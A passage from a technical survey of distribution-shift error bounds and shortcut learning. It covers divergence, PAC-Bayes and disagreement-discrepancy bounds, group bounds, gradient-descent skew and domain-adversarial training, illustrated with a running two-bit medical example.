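Even the remaining terms did not give a useful guarantee. Ben-David and colleagues plotted a version of the bound for training on a mixture of source and target labels, which counts the whole divergence instead of half. With books or DVDs as the source, the estimated divergence was well above 1/2, so that term alone exceeded the error of guessing. They write that the plotted curves are "not meant to be numerical proxies for the true error". They claim instead that sources with a larger estimated divergence led to higher target error, and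 that the bound and the measured error rose and fell in similar ways.

This supports using the divergence to compare sources when $\lambda$ is small for all of them. Otherwise, a developer who ranked features by divergence could prefer a representation that keeps only the shortcut, because that representation has zero divergence in the two-bit example.

### Which bounds can anyone compute?

Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, asked which published bounds could serve as actual guarantees. They listed 25 and found that none of the original papers had computed the whole bound. Most of the bounds contain $\lambda$ or another term that requires target labels. Many also require searching the whole hypothesis class for the worst case, which is intractable for neural networks.

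Only three of the 25 bounds had no unobservable term under covariate shift and overlap, where overlap means that every input possible in the target is also possible in the source. Two of these measured the richness of the hypothesis class in ways that are intractable for neural networks. The third, by Germain and colleagues (2016), used PAC-Bayes theory, which Breitholtz and Johansson then applied to the others.

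A PAC-Bayes bound limits the average error of networks drawn at random from a distribution, rather than the error of one fixed network. The developer chooses a prior distribution over networks, $\pi$, before looking at the data used to evaluate the bound. Training then produces the posterior distribution $\rho$, to which the bound applies. The bound includes a penalty that grows with the KL divergence of $\rho$ from $\pi$, so training that moves the network only a little incurs a small penalty, even when the class of networks is rich.

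To extend this to a new domain, Breitholtz and Johansson weight each source example by $w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x)$. If no weight exceeds $\beta$, then for any $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that the developer fixes in advance,

$$\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \rho}\,\varepsilon_T(h) \le \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \rho}\,\hat{\varepsilon}^{\,w}_S(h) + \beta\,\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \pi) + \log(1/\delta)}{2\gamma(1-\gamma)\,m},$$

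with probability at least $1-\delta$ over $m$ labelled source examples. Here $\hat{\varepsilon}^{\,w}_S$ is the weighted error on the source sample. The proof divides the weighted loss by $\beta$ so that it lies between 0 and 1, applies an existing PAC-Bayes theorem for a single domain, and multiplies by $\beta$ again.

That last multiplication can make the bound much looser when the domain changes. With 50,000 source examples, $\gamma = 1/2$, $\delta = 0.05$ and no shift, the second term stays below 0.1 as long as the KL divergence is under about 2,500. If some weights reach 11, the KL divergence must be under about 224.

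An arbitrary prior can't meet such a limit, because a few passes through the data move a deep network's weights far from any random starting point. Breitholtz and Johansson therefore used part of the source data to choose the prior. They trained a network on that part for one pass, then on all the source data for up to five passes, and centered a normal distribution of equal spread on each of the two resulting sets of weights. The KL divergence then depends on the distance between the two sets. They evaluated the bound only on source data they had not used to choose the prior, since the theorem would not apply otherwise.

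They built two tasks in which covariate shift and overlap held by design and the largest weight was about 11. The first task was to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. Both domains mixed plain digits with digits on photographic backgrounds, but in different proportions. The second task was to recognise chest X-rays without any finding. Its source domain combined one large public collection with 20% of another, and its target domain was the remaining 80% of the second collection (89,696 images).

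Breitholtz and Johansson tested four bounds, and without a trained prior, all four were above 1 on both tasks. With a trained prior, some fell below 1. They call a bound below 1 non-vacuous, although a classifier that guesses already achieves an error of 0.5.

| Bound | Treatment of the shift | Target labels needed? | Result with a trained prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Adds the change in how often two random networks disagree | Yes, for one term | Tightest |
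| Importance-weighted | Weights each source example | No | Close second |
| Multiplicative | Multiplies the source term by the largest weight | No | Looser |
| Kernel distance | Adds a distance between the input distributions | No, but the loss must be smooth enough | The distance dominates |

The network with the lowest bound during training usually did not have the lowest target error, so the bounds did not help in deciding when to stop training.

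The digit task contains a mild shortcut. In the source, a photographic background accompanied one twelfth of the 0s, two twelfths of the 1s, and so on up to ten twelfths of the 9s, and the target received the rest. If all digits are equally common, a classifier that uses only the background would be right about 71% of the time in the source and 29% in the target. Covariate shift still holds, because the digit is legible on either background and determines the label.

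The two-bit example would behave in the same way if $C$ always matched the label. The bits would then conflict on 5% of source inputs and 50% of target inputs, so those inputs would receive a weight of 10. The weighted source error of following $A$ would be $0.05 \times 10 = 0.50$, which is the true target error. If $C$ is right only 90% of the time, the covariate shift assumption fails and the weighted error is 0.16. Importance weighting therefore exposes a shortcut only if the input determines the label in the same way in both domains.

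Breitholtz and Johansson assumed that covariate shift holds, which they acknowledge is untestable, and that the weights are known exactly. In practice a developer would have to estimate the weights, and small errors could have large effects. Overlap is also a strong requirement. It fails outright between photographs of house numbers and handwritten digits, for example, and Breitholtz and Johansson cite work showing that it tends to vanish in high dimensions even when two distributions differ only slightly.

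### Replacing λ with a critic

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, gave up the guarantee for a whole class and bounded the error of a single trained network $h$. They define the disagreement discrepancy between $h$ and another classifier $h'$ as

$$\Delta(h, h') = \varepsilon_T(h, h') - \varepsilon_S(h, h'),$$

the rate at which they disagree in the target minus the rate at which they disagree in the source. Suppose one function $f$ gives the correct label of every input in both domains. Then $\varepsilon_T(h) = \varepsilon_S(h) + \Delta(h, f)$, which is true by definition, since disagreeing with $f$ means being wrong.

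Nobody knows $f$ on the target, so Rosenfeld and Garg train a substitute, the critic. Its training rewards agreement with $h$ on source inputs and disagreement with $h$ on target inputs. They then assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the truth:

$$\Delta(h, f) \le \Delta(h, h').$$

Under this assumption, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \hat{\varepsilon}_S(h) + \hat{\Delta}(h, h') + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S + 4 n_T)\log(1/\delta)}{2\, n_S\, n_T}},$$

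where the hats mark estimates from $n_S$ labelled source examples and $n_T$ unlabelled target inputs that took no part in training.

The proof uses only the identity above, the assumption and Hoeffding's inequality. Because $h$ and the critic are both fixed before the evaluation, only three averages have to be accurate, and the bound does not depend on the VC dimension. With $\delta = 0.05$, about 750 fresh examples from each domain reduce the last term to 0.1, compared with the 98 million calculated above.

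The largest value of the discrepancy over the class is the quantity $d_h$ from the discussion of fixed classifiers, where the bound was source error plus $d_h$ plus $\lambda$. Rosenfeld and Garg drop $\lambda$ and rely on the assumption instead.

They justify it by arguing that the true labels are not chosen to make a particular network fail, so some simple classifier should make the network look at least as bad as the true labels do. Their critics were linear functions of either the network's internal features or its logits (the scores it uses to pick a class). They cite evidence that a linear function of features learned on the source can often classify the target well.

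They tested the bound on 11 image benchmarks, using networks they trained in several ways. The shifts included new subtypes of familiar objects, drawings in place of photographs, corrupted images, later satellite pictures and tumour slides from other hospitals. The table compares the bounds, computed for $\delta = 0.01$, with average thresholded confidence, which estimates error by counting the target inputs on which the network's confidence falls below a threshold set on the source. "Held" gives the share of cases in which the true error was no higher than predicted. The last column separates out domain-adversarial training, which shapes the features so that a domain classifier cannot tell source from target.

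| Method | Ordinary and other non-adversarial training: mean gap, held | Domain-adversarial training: mean gap, held |
|---|---|---|
| Critic on features | 28.1 points, 100% | 19.2 points, 100% |
| Critic on logits | 15.0 points, 98.9% | 9.4 points, 75.0% |
| Critic on logits, no sampling term | 8.3 points, 75.6% | 6.4 points, 41.7% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 6.7 points, 30.0% | 8.4 points, 18.3% |

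A bound with a mean gap of 15 points is useful when a network's accuracy might have dropped by as much as 70 points, as it did in some of these cases. The confidence-based estimate was closer on average, but it overestimated accuracy in seven cases out of ten.

Rosenfeld and Garg had expected the failures with domain-adversarial training. A critic with discrepancy $\Delta$ yields a domain classifier that predicts "target" wherever the critic and the network disagree, and this classifier is right with probability $(1+\Delta)/2$. If no domain classifier can do much better than chance on the learned features, $\Delta$ must therefore be small, even when the target error is high.

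It is unclear how much this assumption improves on assuming that $\lambda$ is small. Up to sampling error, it is equivalent to the bound it is meant to prove, as Rosenfeld and Garg point out. A developer without target labels cannot check it for a new hospital, so the case for it rests on past success on benchmarks and an intuition about simple labelling rules. Other estimators that work without target labels have also succeeded on benchmarks. Rosenfeld and Garg answer that their condition is at least explicit enough to show in advance where it will fail, as it did for domain-adversarial features.

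### The critic and the shortcut

The two-bit example allows the same kind of check for a shortcut. Let $h$ follow $A$, and let the critic choose freely among all 16 classifiers. The best critic follows $C$ and has a discrepancy of 0.36, the value of $d_h$ found earlier, so the bound is

$$0.05 + 0.36 = 0.41.$$

The true target error is 0.50. The discrepancy of the true labels is $0.50 - 0.05 = 0.45$, which is larger than any critic can achieve, so both the assumption and the bound fail. Unlimited data and a perfect search would not help. The ranking is also wrong, since the bound for following $C$ is $0.10 + 0.36 = 0.46$.

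The cause is noise in the core feature. Suppose $C$ is wrong with probability $c$ in both domains. It then disagrees with $A$ on a share $0.05 + 0.9c$ of source inputs and on half the target inputs. The critic finds $0.45 - 0.9c$, and the bound is

$$0.50 - 0.9c.$$

If the core bit were noiseless, the critic would find 0.45 and the bound would equal the true error. Any noise makes the bound lower than the true error, because the critic can copy $C$ but not the labels, which agree with $A$ in the source more often than $C$ does.

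The next table collects the values for following $A$ that each method gives with unlimited data. The true error is 0.50 in both columns.

| Method | $C$ matches the label 90% of the time | $C$ always matches the label |
|---|---|---|
| Basic bound, exact divergence and $\lambda$ | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Basic bound, linear domain classifier and exact $\lambda$ | 0.43 | 0.275 |
| Importance weighting | 0.16 | 0.50 |
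| Disagreement discrepancy | 0.41 | 0.50 |

Only the first row is a valid bound in both columns, and it requires target labels. The column where importance weighting and the critic succeed is also the easier case for the learner, because $C$ has the lower source error there.

These figures assume that the critic takes both bits as input. A critic for a real network takes only the network's learned features as input. If those features encode only $A$, every critic has zero discrepancy and the bound is 0.05, while the true error is 0.50.

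Using logits, which tightened the bounds on the benchmarks, can have a similar effect. Suppose the network outputs a single score, the probability of illness that the source data imply. It is 0.99 when both bits are 1, 0.68 when only $A$ is, 0.32 when only $C$ is, and 0.01 when neither is. A critic that sees only this score can do little more than move the cut-off. It can disagree with the network on only one of the two inputs where the bits conflict, so it finds 0.18 and the bound falls to 0.23. Rosenfeld and Garg observed the general effect, with bounds that became tighter and eventually invalid as they gave the critic fewer components of the features. They propose a warning score based on how quickly the critic learns, but describe it as imperfect.

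### Computed bounds since 2023

Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, put $\lambda$ back into the theorem for when source and target follow different labelling rules. In the two-bit example, this restores the basic bound's value of 0.61. But for computation, they again assume a common labelling rule and set $\lambda$ to zero, which they consider true of most practical cases.

Their improvement addresses a conflict in the critic's training, which rewards both agreement and disagreement with the network on inputs that are common in both domains. They found that this conflict can produce a critic that disagrees more than necessary. They train a domain classifier and multiply the reward for disagreeing on each target input by the estimated probability that the input comes from the target. This requires the further assumption that where the domains overlap, the network is wrong no more often in the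 target than in the source.

Excluding domain-adversarial training, the mean gap for critics on logits fell from 15.3 to 11.9 points on ten of the image benchmarks and a collection of online comments. The share of cases in which the bound held also fell, from 98.9% to 93.4%, although the theorem allowed a failure rate of only 1%.

A shortcut violates the new assumption. All four inputs of the two-bit example occur in both domains, yet the classifier that follows $A$ has an error rate of 5% in the source and 50% in the target. The weighting does not worsen the bound in this case. It remains 0.41 because inputs on which the bits conflict receive a weight of 0.78, which is enough for the critic to still disagree there. If the method treated every input found in both domains as overlap and excluded it, the bound would drop to 0.05.

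Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, proved that with more than two classes, the loss functions used to train the critic can produce the wrong one even with unlimited data. For example, if an input is 0.7 times as common in the source as in the target, a critic that disagrees with the network there raises the discrepancy. But with ten classes, the loss of Rosenfeld and Garg is lowest when the critic agrees with the network wherever this ratio exceeds 0.56. The method then underestimates the discrepancy and reports a bound that is too low.

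Marchant and colleagues propose a different penalty for when the critic agrees with the network on target inputs, $-\log(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the critic assigns to the network's predicted class. They prove that minimising the new loss also maximises the true discrepancy, given unlimited data and an unrestricted critic. The new loss found a larger discrepancy than the earlier one in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and trained model. Its advantage grew when they altered the target images to widen the gap between the bound and the true error.

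With either loss, though, the bounds failed more often than guaranteed when $\delta$ was small. Rosenfeld and Garg had found failure rates within the guaranteed limit, but only after excluding domain-adversarial training. Marchant and colleagues included it, which may explain some of the difference.

Developers can therefore now compute a bound for a deep network from a few thousand examples, and it usually holds on standard image benchmarks. The recent improvements make the critic better at finding disagreements, but they do not supply the missing information about the target's labels, which Chen and Xia's 2026 bound took from labelled target examples. Marchant and colleagues show that the old and new losses are equivalent when there are only two classes, so in the two-bit example the improved critic still finds 0.36 and the bound for the shortcut classifier is still 0.41.

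## What source accuracy says about reliance on a shortcut

A developer who knows which feature is the shortcut can bound the target error using only the source error and the share of examples in each domain on which the shortcut conflicts with the label. This bound does not require a divergence, a critic or $\lambda$.

### A bound from two groups

Divide the examples into an aligned group, where the shortcut matches the label, and a conflicting group, where it doesn't. Let the conflicting share be $p$ in the source and a larger share $q$ in the target. Assume that nothing changes within either group, so that a classifier has the same error $e_a$ on aligned examples and the same error $e_c$ on conflicting examples in both domains. Then

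$$\varepsilon_S = (1-p)\,e_a + p\,e_c, \qquad \varepsilon_T = (1-q)\,e_a + q\,e_c.$$

Multiply the source error by $q/p$. Its second term becomes $q\,e_c$, as in the target. Its first term becomes $\frac{q}{p}(1-p)\,e_a$, which is at least $(1-q)\,e_a$ because $q/p \ge 1$ and $1-p \ge 1-q$. Therefore

$$\varepsilon_T \le \frac{q}{p}\,\varepsilon_S.$$

In the two-bit example, $q/p = 0.50/0.05 = 10$. The bound for following $A$ is $10 \times 0.05 = 0.50$, which is exact because all of that classifier's errors fall in the conflicting group. The bound for following $C$ is $10 \times 0.10 = 1$, although its true target error is 0.10. We can tighten the bound for $C$ because the conflicting group makes up only 5% of the source, so it can account for at most half of a 10% error. The worst case is then $0.50 + 0.50 \times 0.05/0.95 = 0.53$. This is still higher than the bound for $A$, so the core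 classifier ranks below the shortcut classifier. Any bound that depends on the classifier only through its source error must rank them the same way.

With $q = 0.5$, the bound guarantees better-than-chance target accuracy only if the source error is below $p$. If 5% of source examples conflict with the shortcut, a source accuracy of 99% guarantees a target error of at most 10%. If only 1% conflict, the same accuracy guarantees a target error of at most 50%. A given source accuracy therefore provides a weaker guarantee when the shortcut is more reliable in the source.

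When $p = 0$, the ratio is undefined and source accuracy gives no information about conflicting examples. A classifier that never errs in the source may have any target error from 0 to $q$. The same problem can arise with a finite sample. If one source example in a thousand conflicts, a sample of 1,000 contains no conflicting examples 37% of the time.

A developer who has annotated the shortcut in a labelled source test set can do better by measuring $e_a$ and $e_c$ separately. Following $A$ gives $e_a = 0$ and $e_c = 1$, while following $C$ gives 0.10 for both. The formula for $\varepsilon_T$ then gives the true target errors, 0.50 and 0.10, and ranks the two correctly. But conflicting examples are rare, so a test set of 1,000 contains only about 50 of them, enough to measure $e_c$ to within 19 percentage points at 95% confidence.

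### When the groups themselves change

The share $q$ depends on target labels, so the developer has to estimate it from labelled target data or assume a value. Setting $q = 1$ covers every possible share and gives $\varepsilon_T \le \varepsilon_S/p$. No choice of $q$ protects against a change within the groups.

In the A-world, the target where the core bit stops being informative but the drain still is, the groups have the same proportions as in the source. The ratio is therefore 1, and the bound for following $C$ would be 0.10. The true error is 0.50, because $C$ is now right only half the time in each group.

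A shortcut that is constant in the target can also break the assumption. Suppose that $C$ always matches the label and that a classifier predicts illness only if both bits are 1. In the source, it misses the ill patients without a drain, who make up 2.5% of the examples. In a ward where nobody has a drain and half the patients are ill, $q = 0.50$ and the bound is $10 \times 0.025 = 0.25$, but the true error is 0.50. The error exceeds the bound because the conflicting group includes both ill patients without drains and healthy patients with drains in the source, but only ill patients without drains in the target.

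Using four groups, one for each combination of label and shortcut, solves this problem. The factor is the largest ratio of target share to source share among the groups. Ill patients without a drain go from 2.5% of the source to 50% of the target, so the factor is 20 and the bound is 0.50, which is exact. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) uses these four groups and reports the highest error in any of them. If nothing changes within the groups, this worst-group error bounds the target error for every mixture of the four.

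### Why a sufficient core feature may not be enough

If $C$ always matched the label, a classifier that followed it would have no source error, and the group bound would guarantee zero target error too. Training does not always find this classifier, and networks rely on backgrounds even when the object's shape determines the label perfectly.

In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied why classifiers rely on a shortcut even in tasks designed to be easy. In these tasks, the core features determine the label and have the same distribution in every domain. The shortcut takes two values, is independent of the core features given the label, and has its own input coordinate. Labels are $+1$ and $-1$, and the classifier is linear.

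In the simplest such task, the core feature equals the label and the shortcut is $\pm 1$. The max-margin classifier is the one with the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 in the right direction. Gradient descent on the usual losses approaches it if a linear classifier can fit the data perfectly. With weight $u$ on the core feature and $v$ on the shortcut, aligned examples score $u+v$ and conflicting ones $u-v$. Both scores must be at least 1, and the smallest weights that achieve this are $u=1$ and $v=0$, however often the shortcut matches the label.

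In real data, by contrast, some examples are harder than others, and a large group is more likely to contain hard ones. Suppose the core feature measures how clearly an X-ray shows the edge of the lung. The faintest aligned film has a clarity of 0.2, and the faintest of the few conflicting films has a clarity of 1. Using the core feature alone requires $u = 5$ for the faintest film to score 1. The weights $u = 5/3$ and $v = 2/3$ also give both films a score of 1, but their norm is only about 1.8, so the max-margin classifier uses them. It makes no training errors, but it misclassifies any new conflicting film whose clarity is below 0.4.

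Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance geometric skew. They prove that it forces the classifier to use the shortcut whenever fitting the conflicting examples takes much smaller core weights than fitting all the examples. Let these sizes be $w_{\min}$ and $w_{\text{all}}$. One can combine the shortcut with the smaller core weights at a total size of at most $\sqrt{1 + 4w_{\min}^2}$. A classifier that puts only $v$ on the shortcut, with $v$ below 1, must get a score of at least $1-v$ from the core features on every example, which takes weights of at least $(1-v)\,w_{\text{all}}$. Hence

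$$v \ge 1 - \frac{\sqrt{1 + 4w_{\min}^2}}{w_{\text{all}}}.$$

For the X-rays, $w_{\min} = 1$ and $w_{\text{all}} = 5$, so $v$ is at least 0.55. Its actual value is 0.67.

On features computed from handwritten digits, the required weights grew with the number of training examples. Nagarajan and colleagues take this growth as an observed fact without explaining it. When they added a binary shortcut and reversed it at test time, accuracy fell steadily as the shortcut became more reliable in training.

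### A derivation for gradient descent

Even without geometric skew, a classifier that stops training after a finite time keeps some weight on the shortcut. Nagarajan and colleagues derive the exact amount for the simplest task, where the core feature equals the label. Let a share $p$ of the training examples conflict with the shortcut. The exponential loss, which behaves much like the usual logistic loss, is

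$$L(u,v) = (1-p)\,e^{-(u+v)} + p\,e^{-(u-v)}.$$

Gradient descent with very small steps changes each weight at a rate equal to minus the derivative of the loss:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\dot u &= (1-p)\,e^{-(u+v)} + p\,e^{-(u-v)},\\
\dot v &= (1-p)\,e^{-(u+v)} - p\,e^{-(u-v)}.
\end{aligned}
$$

Adding and subtracting these equations separates the two groups:

$$\frac{d(u+v)}{dt} = 2(1-p)\,e^{-(u+v)}, \qquad \frac{d(u-v)}{dt} = 2p\,e^{-(u-v)}.$$

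(The appendix of the paper prints $u+v$ in the last exponent, but its solution is the one for $u-v$.) Multiply the first equation by $e^{u+v}$. The left side is then the derivative of $e^{u+v}$, and the right side is the constant $2(1-p)$. Both weights start at zero, so $e^{u+v} = 1 + 2(1-p)t$. The second equation works in the same way, and the scores of the two groups are

$$u+v = \ln\big(1+2(1-p)t\big), \qquad u-v = \ln(1+2pt).$$

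Half the sum of the scores is $u$ and half the difference is $v$:

$$u = \tfrac12 \ln\big[(1+2(1-p)t)(1+2pt)\big], \qquad v = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1+2(1-p)t}{1+2pt}.$$

The core weight grows without limit, while the shortcut weight levels off at $\frac12\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$. The ratio $v/u$ therefore tends to zero, as the max-margin solution requires, but only at a logarithmic rate. For $p = 0.05$:

| Training time $t$ | Core weight $u$ | Shortcut weight $v$ | $v/u$ |
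|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 3.83 | 1.43 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 8.38 | 1.47 | 0.18 |

Reducing the ratio to 0.01 would take a training time of about $10^{64}$. Throughout training, $v$ is zero if half the examples conflict, and $u$ and $v$ are equal if none do.

Reliance on the shortcut comes from the early training steps, when every example has the same loss and the majority therefore pushes the shortcut weight up. By the time the examples that conflict with the shortcut dominate the loss, all the losses are small and so are the corrections.

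This effect, which Nagarajan and colleagues call statistical skew, does not by itself cause errors in the simplest task. The score $u-v$ is positive at all times after the start, so the classifier gets every conflicting example right and the group bound of zero holds. Errors can appear if the examples within a group change. At $t = 100$, for instance, a shortcut signal 2.7 times as strong as in training would outweigh the core feature.

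Nagarajan and colleagues tested for statistical skew in neural networks by taking equal numbers of aligned and conflicting images and duplicating the aligned ones until they outnumbered the conflicting ones ten to one. Duplicating images does not change the geometry of the data, so any effect must come from the proportions. A fully connected network on digits and a convolutional network on small photographs both became more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut.

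### Large models and memorised exceptions

A model can fit all its training data and still have a high source error, in which case the group bound is weak. This is common among overparameterised models, which have more capacity than they need to reach zero training error. Sagawa and colleagues varied the size of models trained on two image tasks with known shortcuts, Waterbirds and CelebA. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. The researchers weighted the training examples so that each of the four groups counted equally, which requires annotations of the shortcut.

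| Task | Best small model: worst-group training / test error | Models with zero training error: worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 12.4% / 25.6% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 17.7% / 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

The average test error improved with size on both tasks. Without the weights, worst-group error was high at every size.

Sagawa and colleagues explain this by memorisation. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 films from the two-bit example, with enough irrelevant detail to tell every film apart. It has to memorise about 100 exceptions if it follows $C$, but only about 50 if it follows $A$. A large model that tends to memorise as little as possible therefore follows $A$. Weighting the groups equally raises the error of following $A$ to 50%, which steers a small model to $C$. But once a large model fits every example, all the losses are close to zero and the weights make little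 difference.

In simulations, increasing model size worsened performance on the worst group only when the aligned groups were large enough and the shortcut was a clear enough signal relative to the core features. When the groups were equal in size, the largest models did best. This result suggested discarding aligned examples instead of giving them less weight. A large model trained on the remaining examples, less than 5% of the data, performed about as well on average and in the worst group as a small model trained on all of it.

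In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2023) prove that, in a simple high-dimensional linear problem, no learning rule that fits the training data exactly, with even a small margin, produces a classifier that is invariant to the shortcut. They also show that a rule that leaves some training errors can produce one. The theorem does not show that exact fitting always rules out invariance in deep networks.

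### Margins and learning rates

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift!*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attribute shortcut learning to the preference for a maximum margin and propose loss functions that favour equal margins on all examples. In the simplest linear task, aligned examples have a margin of $u+v$ and conflicting ones $u-v$. These are equal only if $v = 0$, so a loss that favours equal margins removes the shortcut without having to wait for a logarithmic term to grow.

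They also conjectured that large learning rates (the size of each training step) reduce reliance on shortcuts by making the margins more equal. Barsbey and colleagues confirmed that large learning rates reduce this reliance, but they did not confirm the explanation. In both digit datasets they checked, the average losses of aligned and conflicting examples were closer together at the low learning rate.

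The paper's explanation is that large steps make the network's scores grow quickly while it still follows the shortcut, making it confidently wrong on conflicting examples. Suppose the scores favour the shortcut's label by $k$. The cross-entropy loss is then $\ln(1+e^{-k})$ on an aligned example and $\ln(1+e^{k})$ on a conflicting one. If 5% of the examples conflict, they contribute 18% of the total loss at $k = 1$ and 98% at $k = 5$. The large learning rate therefore, in effect, gives the conflicting examples more weight without anyone having to identify them.

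The size of the effect depended on the model and the data. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the learning rates tried. In the digit and object datasets, the shortcut was unrelated to the label in the test images.

| Data (shortcut) | Model | Accuracy across learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits (colour) | Fully connected network | 73–76% |
| Coloured digits (colour) | ResNet50, a deep convolutional network | 56–86% |
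| Pairs of digits (the brighter digit) | ResNet50 | 42–96% |
| Objects beside digits (the digit) | Fully connected network | 35.2–35.4% |
| CelebA, worst group | Swin, a pretrained transformer | 41–48% |

Barsbey and colleagues trained most of these networks until they fitted the training data perfectly. Networks with zero training error can therefore differ greatly in how much they rely on a shortcut, and the learning rate can affect that reliance as much as the size of the model does. The gain for the pretrained transformer was modest. The evidence for the mechanism is also partly correlational, in that networks in which conflicting examples dominated the loss at some point in training later had higher accuracy.

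### Can an unbalanced training set help?

Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found a case where more conflicting examples worsened results. They trained small transformers on sequences of five integers from 0 to 19. The label was whether the sum was odd or even, and the shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. They varied the share of training examples in which the two agreed and tested on sequences in which they always disagreed. A run succeeded if the model classified all 2,048 test sequences correctly in at least one check during training. The table gives the success rates over 30 runs with different random seeds.

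| Share of aligned training examples | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 33% | 0% |
| 0.70 | 7% | 43% |
| 0.90 | 0% | 77% |

The results in the one-layer column are consistent with the earlier theories. At a source accuracy of 0.90, the one-layer models got nearly all aligned sequences right and nearly all conflicting ones wrong. This is about the worst result the group bound allows, since the bound is 1 when $p = 0.1$, $q = 1$ and the source error is 0.1.

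Chou and Hoang attribute the larger transformer's success to the same kind of amplification as Barsbey and colleagues do. Once the model has learned the shortcut, the aligned examples have almost no loss left. At the end of training, the conflicting examples produced a gradient about 17 times as strong as that of the aligned ones, and in the successful runs attention had moved away from the largest number. Chou and Hoang point out that these are correlations, and they did not intervene on the gradients to test the cause.

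The 0% at a share of 0.50 means that the models did not learn the parity of the sum. Reliance on the shortcut can't explain these failures, because at that share the shortcut matches the label no more often than chance. In an easier version with integers from 0 to 10, the same transformer succeeded in all ten runs on balanced data. The experiment shows that an informative shortcut can help a model start learning a difficult rule, not that balanced data make a model use the shortcut.

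Success was also often temporary. With stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 runs succeeded at a share of 0.90, but 15 of them later returned to nearly following the shortcut. Deeper models did not do better on every task either. When the label was the remainder of the sum after division by 3 and the shortcut was the remainder of the largest number, a one-layer model had the highest success rate, 50%. Chou and Hoang did not test weighting or discarding examples, so their result does not contradict the benefit Sagawa and colleagues found on images.

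### Generative classifiers

An ordinary, or discriminative, classifier learns the probability of each label given the input. A generative classifier learns how the inputs of each class are distributed and then picks the class under which the given input is most probable. Li and colleagues argue that a generative classifier keeps learning core features because it must model the whole input, including the parts outside the shortcut. A discriminative classifier can bring the loss on aligned examples close to zero using the shortcut alone, and then learns little more from them.

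They trained image generators and language models from scratch to act as classifiers, and compared them with ordinary training and three methods designed to counter shortcuts. They selected all models by accuracy on data like the training data. The benchmarks include slides from an unseen hospital (Camelyon), satellite images taken after the training images (FMoW) and toxic comments (CivilComments). Each cell gives accuracy on data like the training data, followed by accuracy on the shifted data or in the worst group.

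| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Generative classifier | Best of the other three, shifted data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 / 32.2 | 96.8 / 79.4 | 32.9 |
| CelebA | 92.4 / 50.5 | 91.2 / 69.4 | 68.9 |
| Camelyon | 95.2 / 78.3 | 98.3 / 90.8 | 78.3 |
| FMoW | 51.1 / 27.5 | 62.8 / 35.8 | 31.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 / 53.3 | 79.8 / 61.4 | 58.1 |

The generative classifiers did best under shift on all five benchmarks, though only barely on CelebA, and on CivilComments they were 11 points less accurate on ordinary data. The image generators were much larger than the discriminative networks, but model size is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Enlarging the discriminative networks did not help on Waterbirds, and on CivilComments the generative classifiers kept their advantage when both kinds had the same architecture and size (61.4% against 35.7% worst-group accuracy). On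 images, the method is still too slow for most uses.

Li and colleagues use a simplified model to show when the generative advantage disappears. They compare logistic regression with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a generative method that fits a normal distribution to each class. The core feature is normally distributed around the label, $+1$ or $-1$, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The shortcut matches the label 90% of the time, and about a thousand other features are pure noise. With $\sigma = 0.15$, LDA puts almost no weight on the shortcut after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression still relies on it after hundreds. With $\sigma = 0.6$, LDA does worse than logistic regression, both on ordinary examples and on those where the shortcut conflicts with the label. Logistic regression also does better when the noise features vary little.

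With unlimited data, the generative classifier weights each feature by the difference between its class means divided by its variance within a class. For a shortcut with values $\pm 1$, that weight is $1.6/0.36 = 4.4$. The core feature's weight is $2/\sigma^2$, which falls from 89 at $\sigma = 0.15$ to 5.6 at $\sigma = 0.6$. At $\sigma = 0.6$, the classifier errs on 37% of conflicting examples, whereas the core feature alone would err on 5%.

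The generative method therefore relies most on whichever feature predicts the label most consistently in the source. In the two-bit example that feature is the shortcut, $A$, so a generative classifier predicts the label from $A$ and is wrong on half the target, even with unlimited source data.

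## Aligning the two domains in a learned representation

A neural network learns its own features, so training can shape them to make a bound smaller. The divergence is small if the features have nearly the same distribution in the source and the target. If a classifier that uses these features also has a low source error, the first two terms of the basic bound are both small. A developer can measure both terms without target labels, and many adaptation methods train networks to reduce them.

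### Domain-adversarial training

Ganin and colleagues published domain-adversarial training, the best-known of these methods, in 2016. Their network has three parts. A feature extractor $g$ turns an input $x$ into a representation $z = g(x)$. A label classifier $f$ learns from labelled source examples to predict the label from $z$. A domain classifier learns from unlabelled inputs to predict from $z$ whether the input came from the source or the target.

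At each training step, the domain classifier's weights move in the direction that lowers its error, and the feature extractor's weights move in the direction that raises it. The usual implementation reverses the sign of the domain classifier's gradient before passing it back to the feature extractor. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, describe this as a zero-sum game between two networks. The whole procedure approximately solves

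$$\min_{g, f}\; \varepsilon_S(f \circ g) + \alpha\, d\big(D_S^g, D_T^g\big),$$

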